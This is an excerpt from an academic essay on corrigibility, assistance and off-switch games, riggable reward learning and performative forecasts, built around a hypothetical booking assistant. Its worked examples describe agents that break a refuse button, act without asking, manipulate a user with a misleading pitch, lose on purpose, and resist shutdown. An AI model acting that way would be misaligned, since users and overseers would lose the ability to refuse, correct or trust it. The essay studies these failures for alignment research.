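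But the theorem assumes that Rob is trying to make U large, and a forecast doesn't give it that aim. Suppose the value of a hotel booking to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −60, meaning she would pay 60 to avoid it, to 40, meaning she would pay 40 to have it. Any agent with this forecast expects her to refuse with probability 0.6. The ordinary Rob values booking at −10 and asking at 0.4 × 20, or 8, so it asks. An agent that treats people's choices as the opposite of what is good for them, like the coffee server with β = −1, reverses the sign of every amount, so it values booking at 10 and asking at −8. It books the hotel without asking because Alice would probably refuse.

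A formula from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows what went wrong. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is how fast that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if overrides were unrelated to U. Only the first term can make waiting worthwhile, and it is positive only if people tend to allow better actions more often. This is an assumption about people on the hidden-fact reading, but on the forecast reading it is part of the designers' decision to treat people's choices as a guide to what is good for them, so deference also depends on that decision.

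### Three agents and one refuse button

Suppose asking Alice a question lowers her reward by 0.2, and the hotel's value is again between −10 and 90. Rob can now also send her a question with a refuse button that doesn't work and book the hotel whatever she presses. The response-maximising agent counts a recorded approval as 1, a recorded refusal as −1 and no response as 0. Alice likes people to consult her, and the approval-directed agent takes this into account when it predicts her ratings.

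| Option | Expected reward | Expected total of responses | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | 40 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ask, and obey a refusal | 40.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Ask with a broken refuse button, then book | 39.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The latent-reward agent asks Alice to learn how much the hotel is worth to her. If it were already certain that the answer was 60, booking would be worth 60 and asking would be worth 59.8, so it would book without asking.

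The response-maximising agent breaks the button so that no refusal is recorded, and the 10% chance of one no longer lowers its expected score. If a refusal also switched the agent off for the day, the agent would lose the responses to every later request, which is another 4 points for five requests worth 0.8 each. Designers could remove the advantage of breaking the button in this example by scoring silence as −1, but the agent would still have a reason to influence Alice's opinion of the hotel before asking. It is also most willing to ask when it needs the answer least, because asking would score a full point if it were certain that Alice would approve. If it were certain that she would refuse, it would do better to book without asking.

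The approval-directed agent asks because it predicts Alice would rate asking highest. It would ask even if it knew she would say yes. If Alice hated interruptions, she might rate booking 0.8 and asking 0.5, and the agent would then book without asking, however unsure it was about the hotel.

Christiano drew the same contrast in *Corrigibility* (2017). When the overseer presses the off button, he writes, an agent of this kind turns off because the overseer prefers that, "not because it has received new evidence" or because someone has balanced its incentives. He thinks that even without an accurate model of a person, an agent can predict that someone who presses an off button wants the machine to turn off. Yudkowsky suggested that this seems easy only from a human point of view. Christiano replied that recognising whether a plan misleads someone is objectively easier than inventing a misleading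 plan, so an agent clever enough to invent one should be able to predict that the overseer would object. He sets aside the possibility that the predictor fails in situations unlike its training, and concedes that corrigibility learned from data can't protect against that failure.

His argument works best when the person who can press the button also gives the rating. Suppose Alice presses it because she mistakenly thinks Rob is about to book a hotel in the wrong city. If Rob goes by the rating she would give after learning the facts, it may predict that she would rather it had carried on. *Abstract approval-direction* accepts that a user might make exceptions for extreme cases in which the AI has good information. An informed Alice may still want the button to work every time, since she can't count on Rob being right about what she would think. But if she doesn't want that, using her informed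 approval gives Rob a reason to ignore her. Designers who want the button to work even when someone presses it because of a mistaken belief have to use the approval people would give before learning the facts.

A latent-reward agent can behave more like the approval-directed one if people's rewards include being consulted and obeyed. If being asked is worth 2 to Alice, then even if Rob already knows the hotel is worth 60, asking scores 61.8 and booking without asking scores 60. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to whether it evades a shutdown order, because evading the order disrespects the person who gave it. This gives the agent a reason to obey even when it has nothing to learn by doing so. The agent will still weigh that reason against the rest of the reward, and it might book before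 asking if asking seriously risked losing the room.

### Why an uncertain agent might not defer

Neth gives two reasons why uncertainty about Alice's preferences might not make Rob defer to her. The first is that Rob might not value learning. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision-maker foreseeably worse off, roughly because they can still choose what they would have chosen without it. The proof assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case, use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones, or think they could update wrongly may reasonably refuse free information. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real agent would have to approximate it. Neth points out that any probability of updating wrongly, however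 small, makes it rational to refuse information in some situation.

This objection applies unchanged to the forecast reading, because it concerns how the agent updates and makes decisions, whether its probabilities are about hidden rewards or future responses.

Neth's second reason is that Alice's answer might be misleading. She might lie, deceive herself, or say something that Rob mishears. Suppose this happens with probability ε, whether or not she would really like the hotel. With values from −10 to 90, asking is then worth

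0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking is worth 40, so Rob stops asking once ε is above about 1.2%. The less confident Rob, with values from −40 to 60, would keep asking until ε reached about 31%. At any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident Rob would book without asking.

Such a Rob still values information, because it can learn from Alice's answer without having to do what the answer indicates, as deferring would require. Suppose ε is 2% and she says no. Rob now thinks there is an 84% chance that she doesn't want the hotel, but books it anyway, because she would lose only 5 on average if she doesn't want it and gain 45 if she does. Neth calls it cold comfort that an agent like this has an incentive to listen.

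One could reply that an agent shouldn't always defer to people who make mistakes. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Neth accepts that Rob is acting sensibly given its prior. But the prior might be strange. The off-switch game was meant to make AI systems safe even if nobody could write down the right reward function, and writing down the right prior over people's preferences is presumably just as hard.

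On the forecast reading, Alice's "no" can't misrepresent a hidden preference, but it can conflict with her other responses. She might refuse the hotel today and say next week that she wishes Rob had booked it. As with the chess player who takes back a move, the designers have to decide which response counts, and they could decide that a refusal always does. The error rate would then be zero by definition, and Rob would always obey once it had asked. This is an advantage of the forecast reading for anyone who wants a dependable off switch, because a realist can't rule out error by definition. But the same rule would give the toddler control of the car, and it wouldn't make Rob ask if the penalty for asking were above 0.5. The designers would also have to base the rule on whether Alice would refuse if asked, because Rob could avoid recorded refusals by breaking the button.

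### When the human and the AI know different things

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption but kept a perfectly rational human and free questions. In their main example, an AI helps someone delete files. The person knows whether their computer runs the old or the new version of an operating system, and the AI knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

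| The person's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, a person with the old version doesn't know which code they would be approving, and running it is worth −1 on average, so they refuse. A person with the new version expects a value of 2 and agrees. The average value over all cases is 1.

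The AI can do better by running the old code immediately and asking only about the new code. A person who is asked can then infer that the code is new, and can refuse it on the old system and accept it on the new one. The average rises to 7/4. This is the best the pair can do without talking, so an AI that shares the person's goal will run the code without asking them half the time.

Garber and colleagues proved that an AI can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't, and that it never needs to defer if the person knows nothing relevant that the AI doesn't. Giving the person more information can nonetheless make the AI ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the system, the AI always asks a person who knows only the first digit of their version number. A person who knows the full number can judge one of the two kinds of code accurately, provided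 they know which kind the question is about. The AI lets them know by asking only about that kind, and it runs the other kind without permission.

Letting the AI send messages can also make it defer less. Adding one possible message can turn an AI that always asks into one that hardly ever does. But if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. In the file example, an AI that told the person which code it had would let them decide all four cases correctly, for an average of 2.

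Most of this still holds if we read the AI's uncertainty as a forecast of human responses. The payoffs depend on events anyone can check, such as whether the files are gone or the computer has crashed, and what the AI and the person know is also an ordinary fact. Someone still has to decide that a crash is bad, but that is much less controversial than deciding which of Alice's answers to believe.

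Garber and colleagues argue that people could have reason to object to an AI that bypasses them, even when this gives them a higher payoff, because the payoffs may leave out some of what they care about. For example, someone might want the AI to consult them before it deletes anything. An approval-directed agent that predicted this would ask every time, and would accept an average payoff of 1 instead of 7/4 if it couldn't explain which code it had.

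*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) takes a different approach to the same game. Its agent scores five things separately: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and task success. The designers openly choose weights that give deference priority over task success. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable game. The proof doesn't require a press of the off switch to reveal anything about a hidden reward, so the design fits the forecast reading well.

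### A robot the human cannot steer

People can lose control of a robot even if it never touches an off switch. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, a robot that is unsure what the human wants and assumes the human is working alone can build the wrong shape whatever the human does. The first shape needs the last two blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants the first shape. If the human places a block at the side, the robot puts its own on top, and if the human places a block on top, the robot puts its own at the side, so they build the second shape either way.

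The robot can fix this by treating the human's move as a signal. It models a human who knows how a naive robot would respond and picks the move most likely to get the right response. The robot then reads a block at the side as the first shape and a block on top as the second, whatever it believed beforehand. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this strategy is optimal for the full game if every goal has signals that it shares with no other goal, sending the signals does not lower the human's reward, and the human chooses them with near-perfect reliability.

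This result also holds under the forecast reading. The goals are finished shapes that people can see, and the robot's inference is a forecast of how someone who wants a given shape would move. But the forecast is accurate only if people send signals. Someone who wants the second shape but isn't trying to signal may put a block at the side, since either place would do, and the robot will then build the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier criticism that robots of this kind are sensitive to such mistakes. They answer that even if the model is inaccurate, the robot responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome. That is plausible for someone who uses the robot often enough to learn its conventions, but less so for a first-time user.

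### Repeated rounds and fully updated deference

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so a robot that switches off loses no later opportunities. Freedman and Gleave consider a game with 100 rounds and two possible actions. The robot proposes the first action and the human tells it to shut down. The robot can infer that the first action is bad, but the second might still be good, so it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes the second action in the next. Adding a "wait" button fixes this. A human who wanted to hear the other proposal would press "wait", so the robot can now infer from a shutdown command that it has nothing better to offer. A forecaster can likewise treat waiting and shutdown as separate responses. But long plans are harder for people to judge than single actions, and a robot that expects more mistakes from people has more reason to ignore them.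 Freedman and Gleave add that the disobedient robots in their examples mostly pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human just rejected.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that uncertainty about its goal won't make an AI accept shutdown if it expects to learn the goal anyway. Suppose an AI thinks that one of two goals is correct and that its programmers know which. A compromise between the goals would be worth 4, and the programmers could achieve 6 by themselves, so the AI would rather shut down than pursue the compromise. But if it could avoid shutdown, learn the correct goal by watching people and then achieve 9, it would foresee this and resist shutdown from the start. It would average over any uncertainty it could never resolve, which amounts to having a fixed goal. A defender of assistance games can reply that this AI is right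 to stay on, provided that its prior gave the true goal some probability and its beliefs are well calibrated. The danger would then be a bad prior rather than the loss of deference. Critics can agree and still think the problem is serious, because they wanted corrigibility to protect people if the prior was bad, and uncertainty about the reward can't do that once the agent has finished learning.

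On the forecast reading, a fully updated agent's forecasts of human responses can't get any sharper, so it learns nothing from a veto it predicted. This is harmless if its decision rule already treats a predicted veto as decisive, but if the rule treats certain vetoes as errors, people can't change that by repeating them. The defender can't reply that the prior should have included the true reward, because on this reading there isn't one. An agent with perfect forecasts and β = −1 has made no mistake that a better prior would correct. Its designers would have to replace its decision rule, and it would judge their attempt by the rule it already had. An approval-directed agent also learns nothing from a predicted shutdown command, but its obedience doesn't depend on learning. It will accept a new rule if it predicts that its overseer would rate accepting it highest, so sharper forecasts should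 make it more corrigible, as long as they stay accurate in new situations.

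## Whether the agent gains a reason to change the responses it forecasts

An agent that obeys every refusal can still affect how often people refuse. The hotel example has so far assumed that Rob's question does not change Alice's preferences. Neth notes that a proposal might change them, and that an agent that always lets people switch it off could still have a reason to make their preferences easier to satisfy.

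### A pitch that wins more approval and does less good

Suppose that asking is free and that Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. A plain question gets a yes with probability 0.60 and is worth 18. Rob could instead give a misleading pitch that quotes the best reviews and leaves out the building site next door. If Alice then says yes whenever the hotel's real value to her is above −35, she approves with probability 0.95. But the hotels she approves are worth only 12.5 on average, so the pitch is worth 0.95 × 12.5, or 11.875. The pitch is worth less than the plain question because all the extra approvals are for hotels she would be better off without.

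As before, a recorded yes scores 1, a refusal scores −1 and no response scores 0:

| Option | Probability of a yes | Expected value to Alice | Expected response score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | – | 10 | 0 |
| Ask plainly | 0.60 | 18 | 0.2 |
| Give the misleading pitch | 0.95 | 11.875 | 0.9 |

The latent-reward agent asks Alice plainly, because the pitch would distort the information it wants from her. The response-maximising agent gives the pitch. The approval-directed agent's choice depends on which of Alice's ratings it predicts. If it predicts how she would rate the pitch knowing about the building site, it expects a low rating and asks plainly. If it predicts the rating she will enter just after hearing the pitch, while she still believes it, the pitch may have the highest predicted rating.

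Suppose the pitch also impresses Alice so much that she rates each of Rob's next twenty jobs 0.1 higher. This adds 2 to the response-maximising agent's score for the pitch, which is more than the booking could add. It adds nothing for the latent-reward agent, which only has to account for her later ratings being less informative. The approval-directed agent also ignores the 2, because those ratings are for other actions. It gains a reason to change Alice's ratings only if she rates the pitch itself after the pitch has changed her standards. Designers can try to prevent this by asking her about actions other than the one the agent took, a technique called decoupled approval.

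Even an agent that doesn't care whether Alice approves could prefer the pitch. Suppose designers reward Rob only for accurate forecasts, using de Finetti's quadratic rule. If Rob asks plainly and announces 0.60, its expected penalty is 0.24. If it gives the pitch and announces 0.95, the expected penalty falls to 0.0475 because Alice's answer is easier to predict. A pitch that put her off nearly every hotel would score just as well. The quadratic rule rewards honest forecasts but doesn't prevent a forecaster from improving its score by influencing the event.

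### Learning processes that an agent can rig

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, examined agents that learn a reward function while already trying to maximise it. They define a learning process as a rule that gives probabilities to reward functions for each complete history h of the agent's actions and observations. Before acting, the agent can calculate the average reward function it will end up with under a policy π:

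Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R

The first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. The process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy π, from every point in the game, and riggable otherwise.

The process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on which environment the agent is in, so that learning the reward is just learning about the environment:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

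Here μ is an environment, a complete description of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who is choosing between banking and medicine and asks one parent for advice. Whatever that parent says becomes the child's goal. Banking is the easier goal and yields a reward of 10, while medicine yields 1. The type of learning process depends on what the child believes about the parents:

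| The child's belief | Goal after asking the mother | Goal after asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Banking or medicine, 50% each | Banking or medicine, 50% each | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Banking or medicine, 50% each | Banking or medicine, 50% each | Unriggable but influenceable |
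| The mother will say banking and the father medicine | Banking | Medicine | Riggable |

In the first case, the child can learn what both parents think by asking either of them. In the third, the child's choice of which parent to ask determines the career.

In the second case, no fact about the parents settles which career is right. Suppose the mother would say "banking" and the father would say "medicine". A child who asks only the mother becomes certain of banking without knowing what the father would say, while a child in the same family who asks only the father becomes certain of medicine. If a fact about the parents settled the right career, both children would have to be correct, which is impossible.

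A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that gives less reward than an alternative under every one of its possible goals. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. In the third case, the child still asks her and gets 9, because asking the father would lead to a goal that yields only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice, and that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would lead an agent to make one.

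They also trained simple agents on a small grid with the two parents, some money and a stethoscope, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When the mother was certain to say banking, the agent walked to her and back before taking the money, for a total of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9 if knowing her answer had counted as asking her. When both parents were certain to say medicine, the agent avoided them and took the money. Its goal was still an even mixture of the two careers, so it scored 4.9, but it would have scored −0.1 under the goal either parent would have given it. A household assistant that avoided asking a question because it expected an inconvenient answer would have the same fault.

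### A coin flip the agent can reverse

An agent can't change the average goal in an unriggable process, but it may still be able to manipulate the process. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can press a switch that swaps the goals but not the sides. Whether or not it presses the switch, it is equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent presses the switch because it will then always want its own side to lose, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

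In the grid world's milder version, each parent was equally likely to give either answer. The agent asked the father because he was closer, and expected to earn 5.2. But the experimenters had stipulated that the mother's answer was correct. Measured against her answer, the agent earned only 2.45, because half the time she would have disagreed with the father.

### Why a fixed reward and a long-run response behave differently

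The hidden-fact reading makes an assistance game uninfluenceable, because θ is fixed before play. Take any policy π, and average the posterior over all the histories that π might produce:

Σ P(h | π) P(θ | h, π) = Σ P(θ, h | π) = P(θ | π) = P(θ)

The last step holds because the agent's actions can't affect something already settled. The expected posterior therefore equals the prior under every policy, although the agent can choose how much it learns. In the hotel example, Rob starts with a probability of 0.6 that Alice would benefit from the booking. If Rob asks a plain question, this becomes 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, so the average is 0.6. After the pitch, a yes raises it only to 0.632 and a no lowers it to 0. A yes has probability 0.95, so the average is again 0.6.

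Now define θ as the forecast reading suggests, as the long-run share of Alice's answers that are yes. After n answers, the agent's expectation of that share under policy π is

m_n = E[θ | first n answers, π]

The agent's successive estimates form a martingale, as in Doob's theorem, so once the agent has adopted a policy, it can't expect them to drift in a known direction. But the first estimate, m₀ = E[θ | π], can differ between policies.

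For example, suppose the agent's forecasts for plain questions follow a Pólya urn that starts with six red balls and four black, where red means yes. The estimate starts at 0.6. A yes raises it to 7/11 and a no lowers it to 6/11, and the probability-weighted average of the two is still 0.6. For pitches, let the urn start with nineteen red balls and one black. The estimate starts at 0.95, moves to 20/21 or 19/21, and again averages to where it started. Each series of answers is exchangeable, and someone who saw only Alice's answers to pitches would find nothing odd about them. De Finetti's theorem applies to each series separately, but the agent chooses whether to ask a plain question or make a pitch.

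Still, the forecast reading doesn't itself create a reason to manipulate Alice. A forecaster can let θ stand for a pair of long-run shares, one for plain questions and one for pitches. The agent's opinion about that pair has the same expected value under every policy, just as it did for a hidden fact, and a latent-reward agent that keeps its old reward formula will behave exactly as before. The agent can gain a reason to manipulate her when designers define value by the responses she will actually give, for example by defining the hotel's value as the most she would pay. If the pitch makes her willing to pay 35 more for any hotel, she will say yes to the same hotels as in the example, but the hotels' recorded values will now run from −5 to 95. By that measure the pitch is worth 45.125, while a plain question is still worth 18.

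To avoid this, the designers have to say which of the two shares, or which of the two prices, counts. They can't get the answer from the forecasts, since Rob can predict both perfectly.

The hidden-fact reading has its own weakness, because the proof holds only if the same model both forecasts Alice's responses and infers her reward from them. Suppose one part of Rob has learned that pitches get a yes 95% of the time, while another part still treats every yes as sincere. Rob then expects a 95% chance of learning that the hotel is worth 30 on average, and so values the pitch at 28.5. Engineers could build such an agent by accident if they trained the two parts separately, and it would manipulate Alice in pursuit of what it took to be her true reward.

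### Whether unriggable learning is always about a fact

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse to the rule that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, defined on a larger set of environments with its own prior. Under this set and prior, every observation has the same probability as before, and the counterpart gives the same average reward function after every complete history. An agent that maximises expected reward will therefore behave identically under both processes.

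The child who thinks the parents answer independently is again the simplest case. The new process assigns a reward function to each pair of answers the parents might give:

- if both would say banking, 3/2 of the banking reward minus 1/2 of the medical reward;
- if both would say medicine, 3/2 of the medical reward minus 1/2 of the banking reward;
- if they would disagree, half of each.

A child who hears "banking" from the mother thinks the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of the first and third reward functions is the banking reward, as it should be.

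The theorem about rewards resembles de Finetti's theorem, although Armstrong and colleagues don't draw the comparison. De Finetti derived an unknown chance from the judgement that order makes no difference. The theorem about rewards starts with an agent whose choice of policy makes no difference on average, and shows that the agent can be described as learning about an unknown feature of its environment. Both theorems derive the "fact" from a symmetry, so neither shows that the fact already existed.

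The resemblance to de Finetti's theorem is limited. In the theorem, the probabilities of an infinite exchangeable series determine a unique distribution over chances, and a long enough record would reveal the chance. The fact about rewards is not unique, because the construction may produce a different process even if the original was already uninfluenceable. The child could also never observe which pair of answers is the real one, having asked only one parent. The reward functions can assign values that no parent holds, such as minus a half for a career in medicine.

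More importantly for safety, describing a process as learning about a fact doesn't stop the agent from manipulating it. The chess process is unriggable, so the theorem applies to it. The construction adds environments in which the coin would land differently depending on whether the agent pressed the switch, and treats the goal as a fact about which of these environments is real. The agent's behaviour is unchanged, so it still presses the switch and loses on purpose. A designer who wants the protection of a hidden reward therefore has to make the reward depend on something they cared about to begin with, such as what Alice would get out of the hotel. A mathematical representation that contains a hidden reward is not enough.

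### Using the responses people would have given

Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by basing it on a situation the agent doesn't control. They compare three instructions about an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't change that reward. An agent told to maximise whatever the envelope says in an hour's time can write its own reward. An agent told to maximise what the envelope would have said in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on can't influence its reward either, because anything it writes there is no evidence of what people would otherwise have written.

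The general method is to pick a default policy, π₀, and define the reward in each environment by the histories that π₀ would have produced there:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

Rob's default could be to ask Alice a plain question. The standard would then be the answer she would have given to that question, and the pitch loses its appeal because it can't change that answer. In the grid world, the default was to go and ask the mother. Agents trained this way went straight for the money when they knew she would say banking and straight for the stethoscope when they knew she would say medicine.

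This fits the forecast reading fairly well. The standard is still a forecast of a response, and the designers don't have to claim that Alice has a true reward. But once Rob has given the pitch, nobody will see how she would have answered the plain question. De Finetti would treat a forecast of that answer as a bet that both sides call off. Designers can test such forecasts by having Rob ask some randomly chosen people the plain question and comparing their answers with the forecasts.

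The designers also choose the default, and probably no default is neutral. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that people often form preferences while answering a question. For example, people look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the two figures contain the same information. The paper concludes that asking about preferences shapes them. Researchers sometimes do this on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed the question put to people so that their choices would fit the choice model the learning algorithm assumed. It reports that one new wording led to better reward functions, while another, designed around regret, did not do so consistently. A forecaster would count any closer fit as an improvement, so another standard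 is needed to judge which wording is useful.

A more serious drawback is that making the learning process uninfluenceable also limits what human corrections can do. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it is running "will almost certainly be riggable". If Alice can change Rob's goal by correcting it, then Rob can change its goal by influencing her corrections. To prevent this, people must settle in advance what counts as asking, who counts as a parent and which answers matter, and they may get those things wrong.

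### Forecasts made as if nobody would read them

Rob can influence Alice just by making a forecast. If it tells her that she will love the hotel, she may say yes because she believes it. Researchers call a prediction performative if making it changes what it predicts. The 2026 review *When Predictions Shape Reality* says this happens whenever a model's predictions concern people. That is true of most forecasts an assistant would have a reason to make, though not of forecasts nobody acts on.

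Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces this problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast that stays correct after publication can exist. Perdomo shows that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently, even if people react to them in abrupt and irregular ways.

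These forecasts may be worthless even if they score well, because a forecaster can improve its score by controlling the events it forecasts. Suppose an event always happens with whatever probability the forecaster announces. Someone who always announces 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but has an average penalty of 0.25 under the quadratic rule, the worst possible in this case. Someone who always announces 1 has a penalty of 0. *Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes a stable forecaster, which does as well as any other in the world its own forecasts have produced, from an optimal one, which does best when we also count the effect of its forecasts on the world. The first person is stable and the second is optimal, but the second succeeds by controlling events, and De Finetti's way of scoring opinions doesn't separate this from good forecasting.

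Retraining can hide an agent's influence on the responses it forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which engineers fit a model and deploying it shifts the data. If Rob's designers kept retraining it on Alice's answers to its pitches, 0.95 would come to look like her ordinary approval rate.

One remedy is to reward a forecaster only when nobody sees the forecast. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle", an AI that answers questions. A separate system occasionally erases an answer before anyone can read it, and only the erased answers count in training, so the oracle learns to predict what happens when it has no influence. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies because the oracle's reward no longer depends on the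 actual world, where people read its answers. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the erasures happen only in an imaginary world that the system uses for planning.

The drawback is that the published forecast can be wrong. In the 2017 proposal's simulation, a company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. If the profit would otherwise have been 6 and the oracle predicts 6, the actual profit is 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would come true, but the oracle never learns to make it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the answer "describes the wrong world", because anyone who has read it knows they aren't in a world where it went unread.

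This objection is strong if the forecast is meant to predict what will happen, but much weaker if it is meant to be a standard for what the agent should do. Rob needs an accurate forecast of how Alice will react to a pitch to foresee the consequences of giving it, but her reaction to the plain question is a better guide to whether he should book. For that decision, it doesn't matter that the second forecast is wrong if Rob gives the pitch.

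Imagining a world without the forecast also gets harder over time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that if the imagined situation contradicts the AI's training data, any probability may appear valid. There may be little evidence about what someone who has lived with an assistant for years would want without one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that other AI systems may also be making predictions, each trying to predict the others, and finds no clean way to make a model ignore all such loops.

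The alternative is to let the forecaster take its influence into account, but then several forecasts may each come true. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle about her start-up's chance of success. Her investors also read the answer, so announcing 0.1 would make 0.1 correct, and the same is true of 0.8 and 0.9. By picking one of these numbers, the oracle would decide her company's future, and nothing in her question tells it which to pick. Heitzig proposes that it instead report a set of probabilities, chosen by a mathematical rule that leaves it no discretion. In a worked example where the chance is 0.4 if the oracle stays silent, one version of the rule gives a set that includes 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9, and another gives everything from 0.1 to 0.9. The second version doesn't favor any of the three answers, but its range is so wide that the founder would learn very little from it.

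In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) concentrate on how the predictor is trained. It learns from a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after its forecasts are published can reward it or help select it. It can predict that a forecast will change people's behaviour without having learned to make forecasts for that purpose. If several forecasts would come true, a separate program chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit.

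This would deal with the Rob that gives pitches only to improve its accuracy, but not with the response-maximising Rob, which could use a perfectly honest forecaster to learn that the pitch succeeds 95% of the time. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't cover the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. In such an agent, the incentive to manipulate Alice would come from the rule that turns forecasts into actions.

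### Present preferences as the standard

So far the pitch has misled Alice about a hotel. It could instead give her a lasting taste for expensive hotels, so that she really would enjoy them more. The assumption that θ is fixed would then fail, and the hidden-fact reading would no longer give a clear answer either.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting θ change during the game, partly because of what the AI does. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it 100. If the AI maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, it will convert him whenever the interaction lasts more than two steps.

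Judging everything by the preferences Bob has at the start protects him here. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, the AI will work to keep him one and will bring him back if he loses interest. Present preferences can even give the AI a reason to change a person. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his present ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

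The AI could instead use the preferences people would have developed without it. This standard allows for people growing up and changing their minds, but it ignores any improvement the AI might help with, as a teacher or therapist does. It wouldn't help the poet either, since without the AI he would have kept his ambition.

Approval-directed agents rely on a different protection, which is to ignore future ratings. Carroll and colleagues find that a short horizon removes some reasons to influence people but not others. An AI that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, because the first step lowers its reward by 100. But it will show people clickbait that they like at first and resent later, because its horizon is too short to include the resentment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a related weakness in a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The model sometimes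 favoured answers that could undermine users' control over their own beliefs or decisions when better answers were available, possibly because people favour such answers in the short term.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits objectionable influence or is so cautious that the AI may do nothing. The most cautious allows a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to the AI's doing nothing, and then rules out any policy that another permitted policy improves on for some versions without making it worse for any. Suppose the pitch permanently makes every hotel worth 35 more to Alice:

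| Option | Value by Alice's original preferences | Value by her changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask plainly | 18 | 39 |
| Give the pitch | 11.875 | 45.125 |

Both versions of Alice prefer the pitch to nothing, and neither the pitch nor the plain question is better for both, so the rule permits the pitch. The rule is too lenient here because it compares the manipulative Rob with no Rob at all, whereas Carroll and colleagues worry that it is too restrictive. A designer who thinks Rob should be compared with an honest assistant has to build that comparison into the rule.

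## What experiments show about inferred rewards and trained approval

Rob and Alice are imaginary and their choices followed from made-up numbers, but researchers have trained real systems that resemble the latent-reward, response-maximising and approval-directed agents. No published experiment seems to test the forecast reading directly, and one would be hard to design because the reading changes none of an agent's calculations. Researchers have instead tested narrower questions, such as whether an agent benefits from keeping a reward variable beside its forecast of behaviour, and whether training on approval stops an agent from pursuing future ratings.

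### A building assistant that predicts the plan and the person

Earlier experiments with assistance games used fewer than 20 possible rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft assistant for a game with more than 10^400, because each possible house corresponds to a different reward parameter θ. Only the human sees the blueprint of the house. Both players move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, placing and breaking blocks. A correct placement or removal adds 1 to the reward and an incorrect one subtracts 1, whichever player makes it.

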